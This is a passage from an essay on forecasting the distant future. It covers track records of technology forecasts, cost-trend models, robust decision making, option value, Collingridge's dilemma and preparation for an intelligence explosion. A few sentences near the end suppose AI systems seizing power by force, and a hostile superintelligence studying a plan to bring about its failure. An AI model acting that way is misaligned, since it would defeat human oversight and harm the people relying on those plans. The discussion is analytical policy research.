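She can avoid the mistake by planning both bets together, because accepting both is better than refusing both at every probability in her range. DiGiovanni responds similarly to the related argument that people who cannot compare their options will end up paying for nothing. He says it assumes that they must judge each choice in a sequence separately, an assumption he finds much less plausible than his own premises. Planning choices together works for two bets about rain, but it would be much harder over a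 career of charitable decisions, because the later choices are themselves among the things nobody can foresee.

One of the forum's essays discusses mixed actions, in which a person lets chance decide between options. Suppose a donor can secure a benefit of 40, back a project that yields 100 only if some theory is true, or back another that yields 100 only if the theory is false. If she has no idea how probable the theory is, she can't rank any two of these options. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the two projects, her expected benefit is 50 whatever the theory's probability, which is better than 40. So even a very wide range of probabilities can leave some options worse than others. However, the example depends on two projects that succeed under exactly opposite conditions, and charities rarely come in such pairs.

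According to DiGiovanni, several critics argue that people have to choose something. He agrees, but replies that having to choose does not give anyone an impartial reason for the choice. A traveller at an unmarked fork has to take one of the roads and may reasonably pick the prettier one, but should not claim to have worked out which leads to the town.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people's guesses about the distant future are better than chance. If they are even slightly better, defenders of best guesses can argue that ignoring them would be wasteful, just as a chess player who cannot calculate every line still does better by playing the move that looks strongest. But a chess player learns within hours whether such moves win games, and nobody gets such feedback about the next million years. DiGiovanni grants that research on near-term forecasting provides some weak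 evidence for trusting people's judgement. However, he thinks the ideas people come up with are probably a biased sample, for instance because they notice the interesting ones first, and he doubts that anyone knows how to weigh these two considerations. Old forecasts offer a partial test, since people who made predictions decades ago could not list everything that would happen either, and we can now check how often they were right.

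## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) by asking eight judges to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 something that had not happened but still might, and a 5 that the judge could not imagine what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

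About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The judges gave the best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave the worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap ground-based missile defence. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no more than half in any other field.

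Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered whether they might have meant something weaker (*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, 2016). He thought not, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of 83%, so they should have thought everything on the main list more likely than that. Of 100 such forecasts, they should have expected at least 83 to come true.

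A set of military forecasts did better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions in their own fields. They counted a prediction as entirely true if anyone in any country had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, and they could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

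In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, written for the consultancy Arb Research, Leech (2022) graded the nonfiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The client wanted people who had thought hard about future technology but had not become famous just for being right. Leech concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

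Some professional futurists have done much worse, at least when graded strictly. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or nearly correct. A sceptical reader who went through the same list put the figure at 7%. That reader gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, but could not score several other well-known futurists, mostly because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future.

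### Why the scores disagree

The graders used partly different criteria. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts reaching 11 or more years ahead succeeded. In that study, the predicted event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A device predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. The scientists who graded forecasts for Kott and Perconti would have passed the same device if it had appeared in 2003.

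| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower | about 45% |
| 81 military technologies | about 20 to 29 | A working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 | Happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Technology forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

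The score for the 81 forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed depends on what counts as a pass. It rises from 76% to 81% if a forecast passes when it is at least half true, and to 89% if it passes when it pointed to a field in which engineers have made significant progress and are still investing. The last standard is quite generous, because people can work for decades on a device that never becomes useful.

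Some predictions are also easier to get right than others, such as predictions that something will not happen. The mental health forecasters said that nine of their 18 scenarios would not occur, and one of the predictions counted as correct in the military list was that laser weapons would not be available. A cautious person can build a long record of correct predictions this way. The reader who gave Kurzweil 7% gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan made conservative predictions and bet against other people's bold ones. His record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but a planner could learn little from it about what engineers would invent.

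Military forecasts may also be partly self-fulfilling. Armies fund the technologies their advisers expect, so a prediction of a robotic scout vehicle can lead someone to fund one. Kott and Perconti did not try to measure this effect, which might explain some of their forecasters' success.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed many long-range forecasting exercises and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Forecasters often write too imprecisely to be graded, and they seldom state how confident they are. Even when forecasts are precise, the information needed to check them may be hard to find. Usually nobody recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary expert would have predicted at the time, so it is hard to judge whether a score of 45% is good. Many forecasters also had little reason to care about accuracy, since futurists can sell books without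 being accurate. Few studies were designed to show which methods helped.

The most consistent result is that forecasts about computing and communication do better than the rest. Albright suggested this was because the cost of these technologies was already falling steadily in 1967, and forecasters could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti found a similar advantage half a century later but thought the reasons were far from obvious.

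### How accuracy falls with distance

To measure how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead, researchers need forecasts by the same people, about the same subjects, over several time spans. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of these. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, asked 47 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022.

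The researchers graded each forecast by its Brier score,

(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, the table includes a simple rule that gives every case the average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

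| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, but partly because more had changed by then, which also made the simple rule less accurate. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had only about half the rule's error. On average, they had assigned a probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did go nuclear and 9% to the others. The border forecasters had about two-thirds of the rule's error at 10 years but nearly nine-tenths at 25, so most of their advantage had disappeared. Specialising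 in borders did not improve accuracy, however far ahead the forecasts looked.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists had better science to draw on, because bomb engineering is much better understood than the causes of secession. They also warn against making too much of the results. They had chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, the groups were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers during the period.

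In 1997 the specialists gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years, whereas the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear war in that decade would have reversed the ranking. One run of history is not enough to tell whether the specialists understood the danger better or were lucky.

These questions were about which countries would acquire a weapon that already existed, so none of the forecasters had to predict a new kind of weapon.

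### Technology costs as a random walk

Albright's explanation for the success of computer forecasts suggests extending trends instead of asking for opinions. Moore's law originally described the growing number of transistors on a chip. Its general form is the claim that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) turned this claim into a statistical model and applied it to historical data on 53 technologies.

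They treated cost as a random walk with drift. A walker who drifts downhill but stumbles at every step will probably end up lower, though nobody can say exactly where. In the simplest version,

log(next year's cost) = log(this year's cost) + *μ* + shock

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative for a falling cost, and the random shocks have an average of zero and a typical size *K*. To forecast *τ* years ahead, one measures the average yearly change over the past *m* years and assumes it will continue.

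The forecast can go wrong because of new shocks or because the past average was a poor guide to *μ*. If shocks in different years are independent, their variances add up to *K*²*τ*. The estimate of *μ* has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and any mistake in it is repeated every year, which adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The typical error in the logarithm of the cost is therefore

*K* √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

For short forecasts, the error grows roughly with the square root of the forecast period. Once that period is longer than the period covered by the data, the error grows almost in proportion to it. Twenty years of data are a fair basis for forecasting ten years ahead, but a weak one for forecasting forty.

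Suppose a solar panel costs $100 today. Over the past 20 years the logarithm of its cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, or about 9.5%, with shocks of typical size 0.15. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the model gives these forecasts:

| Years ahead | Middle forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance | Chance of costing more than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $78 to $106 | 26% |
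| 5 | $61 | $42 to $88 | 9% |
| 10 | $37 | $21 to $66 | 4% |
| 20 | $14 | $5 to $35 | 2% |
| 40 | $1.83 | $0.35 to $9.50 | 0.7% |

Forecasts further ahead give a wider range of possible prices, but the forecaster can be more confident that the price will have fallen. After 40 years the top of the range is 27 times the bottom, but nearly all of the range is far below $100. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows part of one year's shock to carry over into the next. If bad years tend to follow bad years, the ranges should be wider than those given here.

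Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from the data available at earlier dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and for how far ahead they were forecasting, the errors of very different technologies fit the same distribution. Users of the model can therefore get a tested estimate of how wrong a forecast is likely to be, which Kahn and Wiener's readers did not have.

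The main alternative is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found Wright's law slightly more accurate.

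Cost can be predictable even when nobody can foresee the inventions that reduce it. A solar panel gets cheaper because of thinner wafers, faster saws, larger factories and better contracts with suppliers. If one improvement fails, another may make up for it, and the forecaster does not need to know which. Similarly, an insurer can predict the number of house fires in a city without knowing whose house will burn. Popper's argument therefore does not apply, because extending the cost trend does not require predicting the content of any discovery.

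This method is convenient, but it forecasts only the cost of something people already make. In 1870, a cost curve for kerosene might have predicted cheaper lamps, but not electric light. The 53 technologies are also all ones that people kept making and measuring for years, so the data probably include too few that stalled early.

The model also assumes that the process behind the trend stays the same. A superintelligence that took over research might change *μ* itself, and past shocks in human industry would be little help in estimating by how much.

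### Whether, when and with what effects

Many forecasts claim that a technology is possible, that it will arrive by a certain date, and that it will have certain effects. Albright's middle rating, for an innovation that might still come, separates possibility from timing. For example, engineers could have built automated department stores by 2000, but shoppers did not particularly want them, so forecasts of these stores were right about the engineering and wrong about the date.

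Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb before he knew of any element that would sustain one. He had a good argument that physics allowed the reaction, which he thought of in 1933 and applied to patent in 1934. In 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret because it could lead to a bomb.

Leo Szilard had thought about the nuclear chain reaction longer than anyone, but he did not foresee when it would become practical. He considered beryllium and later spent time on indium, and neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there no longer seemed any reason to keep his chain-reaction patent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had just found evidence that neutrons split uranium, the discovery that made a chain reaction practical, and they sent their paper to a journal that same week.

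The effects of nuclear weapons were even harder to forecast than the weapons themselves. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which Szilard had read, describes atomic bombs and places the decisive scientific advance in 1933. In the novel, a terrible war in the 1950s leads the survivors to form a world government. In reality, the United States used two bombs in 1945, and then rival states built tens of thousands more without using any of them in war. Wells was remarkably close about the weapon, but his political forecast was wrong and would have misled anyone who planned around it.

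A larger set of forecasts fits this pattern. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Whether a machine works depends on physics, but its effects also depend on what millions of people decide to do with it. Wise also found that experts in a technology predicted its future no better than other people did.

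Dates probably need the widest margins of error of the three. *Futurism's Track Record* recommends broad ranges for the timing of innovations, and advises forecasters to follow the many inputs to innovation instead of simply counting years. Szilard could have done this to some extent by tracking how many elements physicists had tested with neutrons, which was a better measure of progress than the date.

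### Forecasts about AI

Good and Vinge both gave dates for machines more intelligent than people. Good wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. A critic had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

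The first deadline passed in 2023 without such a machine, though it is harder to judge whether people had the means to build one. As of October 2026, machines surpass people at many intellectual tasks, but nobody has shown one that surpasses them at nearly all. Vinge was right that no such machine would appear before 2005, and his range has a little over four years left. He based his estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, the kind of trend Farmer and Lafond found predictable, but he had no comparable record of how much hardware a superhuman mind would need. He also gave no probability, so even if no such machine exists by 2031, that will not show exactly how wrong he was.

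More recent forecasters have erred in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute wrote that recent test results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

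*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When its writers checked the 2025 portion, they found that measured progress had been slower than in the scenario. Its most dramatic events are still in the future, so nobody can assess them yet.

Progress has been steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Anyone who extended the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would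 have been close to right nine months later, without knowing which problems the next systems would solve.

But nine months is a short test, and before April 2024 the index was rising only about half as fast. A forecaster who extended that earlier line would have been about 14 points too low after two years. The index also has no fixed connection to particular abilities, so a chemist who knew next year's score still would not know whether a machine could design a new catalyst.

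### The questions nobody asked

Every score so far is a share of the predictions that somebody made. Albright's judges could say how many of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had arrived, but not how many important innovations were missing from the list. These are separate measures:

accuracy = correct predictions / all predictions

coverage = correct predictions / all important innovations that arrived

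About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 predictions were correct. If 60 comparable innovations arrived by 2000, their list covered 75% of them. If 450 arrived, it covered only 10%. Their accuracy would be about 45% in both cases, so a reader could not tell from it what share of the innovations they had predicted.

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that forecasters missed, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. They point out that a country could suffer a catastrophic surprise from a weapon its forecasters had never mentioned, even if those forecasters scored 0.76 or better.

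One famous forecast is *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a long survey published in 1937 by the United States government's National Resources Committee. It correctly expected television, plastics and the mechanical cotton picker to matter, but it missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar and the jet engine, which were all in use within eight years.

A few people already knew of some of these possibilities. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, engineers in several countries were working on radar, and Szilard's patent was in the Admiralty's secret files. The committee missed them because those people did not tell it or could not persuade it. A wider search might have found some of them, but not something that nobody had yet imagined.

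Historians could better measure the share of important technologies that forecasts covered. They could ask people who had not seen the old forecasts to list the most important technologies of 2000, then look for each one in books from 1967. They would again have to decide how to divide technologies into kinds, but a planner deciding how much probability to reserve for surprises would learn more from even a rough estimate of that share than from another count of correct predictions.

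Tetlock and colleagues note that ideally one would grade forecasters on a random sample of all the questions that matter, but nobody knows how to define that set. They suggest that believers and sceptics take turns choosing questions that will be hard for the other side. This would stop either side from picking only easy questions, but both could still choose only questions they could think of.

Possibilities that people cannot understand are even further outside the record. Kahn and Wiener could list only innovations they understood well enough to describe, and Albright's judges, 33 years later, could credit only those they understood well enough to recognise. People also made nearly all of these inventions, so the scores measure how well forecasters predicted the work of inventors with roughly the same kind of mind. If a far more capable inventor made something that neither the forecasters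 nor the judges could understand, it would not be on the list, and the judges would not count it as missing.

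## Choosing plans when the future cannot be described

People can often prepare for trouble without being able to describe it. A firm that spends £200,000 a month and keeps £1.2 million in the bank can lose all its income for six months and still pay its staff. The cause could be a fire, a lawsuit or a rival's product that nobody at the firm had imagined. The reserve works because many different misfortunes would have the same effect, a loss of income, and the owners only have to foresee that effect. If the money could have earned an extra 5% elsewhere, the reserve costs them £60,000 in every year when nothing goes wrong.

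The human body prepares for infections in a similar way. As certain white blood cells develop, they shuffle segments of their genes more or less at random, producing receptors in an enormous variety of shapes. When a receptor fits part of an invader, that cell multiplies and its descendants release antibodies. Early in the twentieth century, the immunologist Karl Landsteiner attached artificial chemicals to proteins and injected the modified proteins into animals. The animals made antibodies that recognised the chemicals, even though some of the chemicals had probably never existed until chemists made them.

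Such defences have limits. Money in the bank is useless if no remedy is for sale, and antibodies do nothing against radiation. General-purpose defences can also do harm. The body destroys most immune cells whose receptors fit its own tissues, but the survivors can cause diseases such as type 1 diabetes. So a planner who cannot describe the danger still has to judge what effects it might have and what the defence itself could damage. This is usually easier for a firm, which only has to survive, than for DiGiovanni's impartial altruist, who has to consider effects on the whole future.

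### Scenario planning

Many organisations plan for an uncertain future by describing several versions of it. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a common procedure. A company starts with a decision, such as whether to build a factory, and lists the outside forces that could affect the outcome. It picks out the most important and uncertain ones, writes three or four stories in which they develop differently, and considers how each option would do in each story. Some groups also choose early signs to watch for, so they can tell which story is coming true. Shell reportedly reacted faster when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a scenario.

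A few stories can make managers take unwelcome futures seriously, but they leave out most of the possibilities. If six uncertain factors can each be low, medium or high, they can combine in 729 ways, and four stories cover only four of them. The choice of stories is also likely to be biased. Lempert and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer stories about one dramatic event, so planners may neglect problems that build up slowly. Scenario planning also gives planners no systematic way to compare their options across the stories.

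### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, a method that researchers developed at the American policy institute RAND, uses computers to examine many more futures. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working on climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect models could help people prepare for the next war instead of the last one. The researchers wanted a robust plan, one that does acceptably in many different futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. The method has four main steps:

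1. The people making the decision list their aims, their possible plans and the things they are unsure about. Analysts then build a computer model and run it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions.
2. The analysts search the results for futures in which a plan fails, and work out what those futures have in common.
3. They revise the plan to deal with this weakness and test it again, until the decision-makers are willing to accept the remaining risks.
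4. They choose signposts, which are things to measure as time passes, and agree in advance what to do if a measurement crosses a certain line.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California, used the method. In 2005 the agency adopted a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the plan did not allow for climate change. Two years later, RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures that differed in climate, economic and social conditions, and how well the agency carried out the plan. The agency counted the plan as failing in any future where its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

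The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Costs were high only when three of the six uncertain factors the analysts examined occurred together. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaked into underground reserves had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. The managers then asked which remedies they needed immediately and which could wait. RAND compared fixed plans with adaptive ones, under which the agency would check the projected supply shortfall every five years and act if it passed a set threshold.

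| Plan | Futures with high costs, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original 2005 plan | about 120 |
| Original plan with five-yearly checks and updates | about 30 |
| Checks, plus more recycling and storage of surplus water now | 25 |
| All the proposed improvements now, without checks | almost none |

The agency chose the third plan because making all the improvements at once would have been much harder. Most of the benefit came from the checks, which didn't require the agency to decide in 2007 how dry the region would become.

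The method does not require anyone to estimate how likely each future is, so these figures do not mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. The improvement from 120 to 25 was also calculated in a model, so it shows that the new plan deals better with the problems the analysts included, but not how well it will work in practice.

The method can sometimes settle a disagreement that a forecast cannot. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew the scheme. Two government bodies estimated that the scheme would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an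 attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The scheme saved taxpayers money under almost any assumption about Congress except that it would pay nothing. The researchers could therefore see that the official estimates depended on an unlikely assumption, without predicting the next attack or exactly what a future Congress would do.

### Futures that the model leaves out

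A computer can combine assumptions in ways that people would overlook, but people still choose which assumptions to include. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a detailed simulation of 162 countries, to test policies for the twenty-first century. They decided against it partly because it assumed that markets would keep working throughout the century. Some scholars feared that markets and governments might collapse, but the simulation could not produce a collapse, so every policy tested in it would have appeared to prevent one.

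They used a simpler model instead, in which a rich North and a poor South try to grow without ruining the environment. The most promising plan, Safety Valve, aimed to stop pollution from rising within about ten years, but let each region relax its policies if they cost more than 1% of its income in any year. The researchers tested the plan by measuring its regret in each future, meaning how much worse it did than the best alternative. Regret was high in only 51 of 2,278 futures. If all the futures were equally likely, Safety Valve was a better bet than the leading alternative. It would stop being the better bet only if each of those 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of almost a fifth.

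In the worst of these futures, Safety Valve's flexibility backfired. Reducing pollution was so expensive that the plan's cost limit took effect, and pollution kept rising. People in the South turned out to be extremely vulnerable to it, and waves of epidemics followed. A plan with modest, fixed targets would have crippled the South's economy but done less harm overall. The cost limit made Safety Valve work well in many other futures, but here it led governments to give up on reducing pollution when reductions were most needed.

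The researchers then asked a group of advisers for surprises that might defeat the plan. The advisers suggested a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in virtual worlds and do not care about anything familiar to us. Safety Valve held up fairly well, but the technological surprise weakened the case for it. With that surprise, the futures in which the plan failed needed to be only five times as likely as the others, instead of nearly ten, for the alternative to be better. Lempert and colleagues admitted that advisers with more time would undoubtedly have found surprises that cast more serious doubt on the plan.

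The test therefore cannot show that a plan is safe against possibilities nobody has thought of. Signposts can partly make up for this if they track effects instead of causes. The Californian agency's five-yearly check would reveal a growing shortage whether it came from drought or from an industry that did not yet exist. But it measures only the quantity of water, so it could miss a new kind of contamination.

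The method also suits natural hazards better than intelligent opponents. Droughts don't depend on a water agency's plan, but a hostile superintelligence could study the plan and deliberately bring about one of the few futures in which the plan fails. Success in 98% of the tested futures would therefore give little assurance against such an opponent.

### What it is worth to wait

An adaptive plan is useful because it leaves some decisions until people know more. The value of keeping a choice open in this way is called option value, and in simple cases it can be calculated.

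Suppose a government is considering whether to release an imported insect that eats a troublesome weed. There is a 50% chance that the insect eats nothing else, in which case farmers gain £100 million in each of the next two decades. There is also a 50% chance that it attacks other plants, in which case the country loses £80 million in each decade. Nobody can remove the insect once it has spread. If the government releases it now, the expected value is

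0.5 × £200 million − 0.5 × £160 million = £20 million

Alternatively, scientists could spend the first decade testing the insect in sealed greenhouses. If the tests cost nothing and settle the question, the government will release the insect in the second decade only if it is harmless. The expected value of waiting is therefore

0.5 × £100 million = £50 million

Waiting is better, even though it gives up any gain in the first decade. If the government had to commit today, its best choice would be to release the insect, with an expected value of £20 million. The option of deciding later is therefore worth another £30 million.

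Now change one figure. Suppose that a cheap treatment can wipe out the insect after the first decade, so that the loss in the second decade falls from £80 million to nothing. Releasing it now is then worth

0.5 × £200 million − 0.5 × £80 million = £60 million

This is more than the £50 million from waiting, so the government should act. Acting would still be right if the treatment cost up to £20 million. The insect is as likely to do harm as before, but the government can now correct its mistake.

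Waiting can also close off other options. The weed may spread and drive farmers off the land, so even a harmless insect would bring less benefit later. In the original example, if the gain in the second decade fell below £40 million, waiting would be worth less than £20 million and releasing the insect now would be better. A neighbouring country might also release the insect first, making the decision for both countries.

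The calculation assumes that the government knows what it might learn and what it could do in response, so it can't include the value of being able to respond to something nobody has thought of. That value may be one of the best reasons to keep a choice open.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting helped the government because its scientists could learn about the insect without releasing it. With many technologies, people learn the most important things only after wide use, when change has become slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the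 dust they raised from untarred roads.

A technology becomes harder to control partly because people arrange their lives around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the technology also gains supporters with an interest in keeping it. Someone who bought a house ten miles from work because he owned a car will probably oppose restrictions on driving, regardless of what people have since learned about exhaust fumes.

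In the insect example, Collingridge's problem arises if the government learns nothing from the greenhouse tests. After ten years, a release would be worth only £10 million.

| Assumptions | Release now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can remove the insect; tests settle the question | £20 million | £50 million |
| A free treatment can remove it after a decade; tests settle the question | £60 million | £50 million |
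| Nobody can remove the insect; tests reveal nothing | £20 million | £10 million |

In the last case, the calculation favours releasing the insect now, even though this carries a 50% chance of a £160 million loss that nobody can stop. A cautious government might reasonably refuse. It might also look for a middle course, such as releasing the insect on a remote island, where people could learn from its effects and contain most of the damage.

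Collingridge similarly recommended choosing decisions whose errors people can find quickly and correct cheaply, since they will make mistakes they cannot foresee. An electricity company that builds ten small power stations one after another, instead of one enormous station, can change the design after the third. But small stations may produce more expensive electricity.

The dilemma describes a common pattern, but both halves have exceptions. Workers died making the lead additive for petrol in 1924, and doctors soon warned about the exhaust, but American companies went on selling leaded petrol for cars for some 70 years. Refrigerants that damage the ozone layer came into use around 1930, and nobody recognised the danger until 1974. In 1987 governments nevertheless agreed to cut production, although the chemicals were by then in refrigerators all over the world. It helped that manufacturers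 could develop substitutes.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 critical review of Collingridge's work, Genus and Stirling find the idea of control itself problematic. Thousands of firms and millions of customers shape a technology such as the car, so it is often unclear who, if anyone, steers it.

Collingridge also assumed that people would eventually understand a technology's effects. If a superintelligence invented something incomprehensible, people might come to depend on the invention without ever understanding its effects. They could still notice crops failing or people falling ill, and stop using the invention if they had kept a way to do without it.

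### What to prepare before an intelligence explosion

It might be better to delay some preparations for superintelligence until people understand it more, or until it can help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) try to work out which ones. They expect that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. People who take this possibility seriously often think the only preparation that matters is making sure a superintelligence has the aims its makers intended. They reason that if it does, people can ask it to solve their other problems, and if it doesn't, people will have lost control and other preparations will have been pointless.

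MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems are better left until AI can help. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, for example, searching for drugs by hand today brings only a short-lived benefit. But they argue for starting now if a problem will arrive before a superintelligence can help, or if some chances to solve it will have passed by then. They also favor work now that would make that help arrive sooner or make it easier to use.

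| When to act | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Now | The problem comes first | A small group uses less advanced AI to seize control of a country |
| Now | Early rules may last | A new treaty on resources in space |
| Now | The work takes years | Setting up institutions and teaching officials about AI |
| Now | Help will be useless if nobody can use it | Removing rules that keep civil servants from using advanced AI |
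| Later | A superintelligence could do the work much faster | Searching for new drugs by hand |
| Mostly later | The problem will probably arrive late | Nanotechnology |

The strongest example is an agreement to share power. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence and controlling everything afterwards. It may prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of the world's resources is worth far more to it than the last. Its rivals may feel the same, so they could all agree to share while nobody knows who will win. Once there is a winner, it has no reason to agree. Governments that put off negotiating until the situation is clearer would therefore lose the chance to make this agreement. Even an early agreement would need some way to make the winner keep its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very challenging.

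Their criterion depends on forecasts of which problems will arrive first, and past technology forecasts suggest that people often get such timing wrong. If nanotechnology arrived earlier than they expect, for example, it would belong with the urgent problems. They partly allow for this by suggesting that at least some people develop expertise in nanotechnology now. They also recommend measures that would help in many futures, such as better government decision-making and institutions that can deal with problems nobody has yet conceived.

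They argue that much of this preparation would cost little if no intelligence explosion happened, and compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts. Preparation can be worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. For example, a measure that costs £1 million and would save £50 million in an intelligence explosion is worth taking if the chance of one is above 2%. Training civil servants to use AI may well be such a measure.

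But the comparison with insurance fails for measures that could make things worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes several possible examples. Putting all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would give whoever ran it dangerous power. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to seize power by force, but might also rule out some ways of making them safe. The paper also suggests speeding up some AI research now to leave less room for a sudden jump later. This would backfire if people turned out to need the extra years more than a gentler pace.

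MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose agreeing in advance on a signpost that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, the start could be hard to recognize because each small advance may seem unremarkable. Agreeing early could prevent a long argument at a critical time, but only if governments had already decided how to respond.

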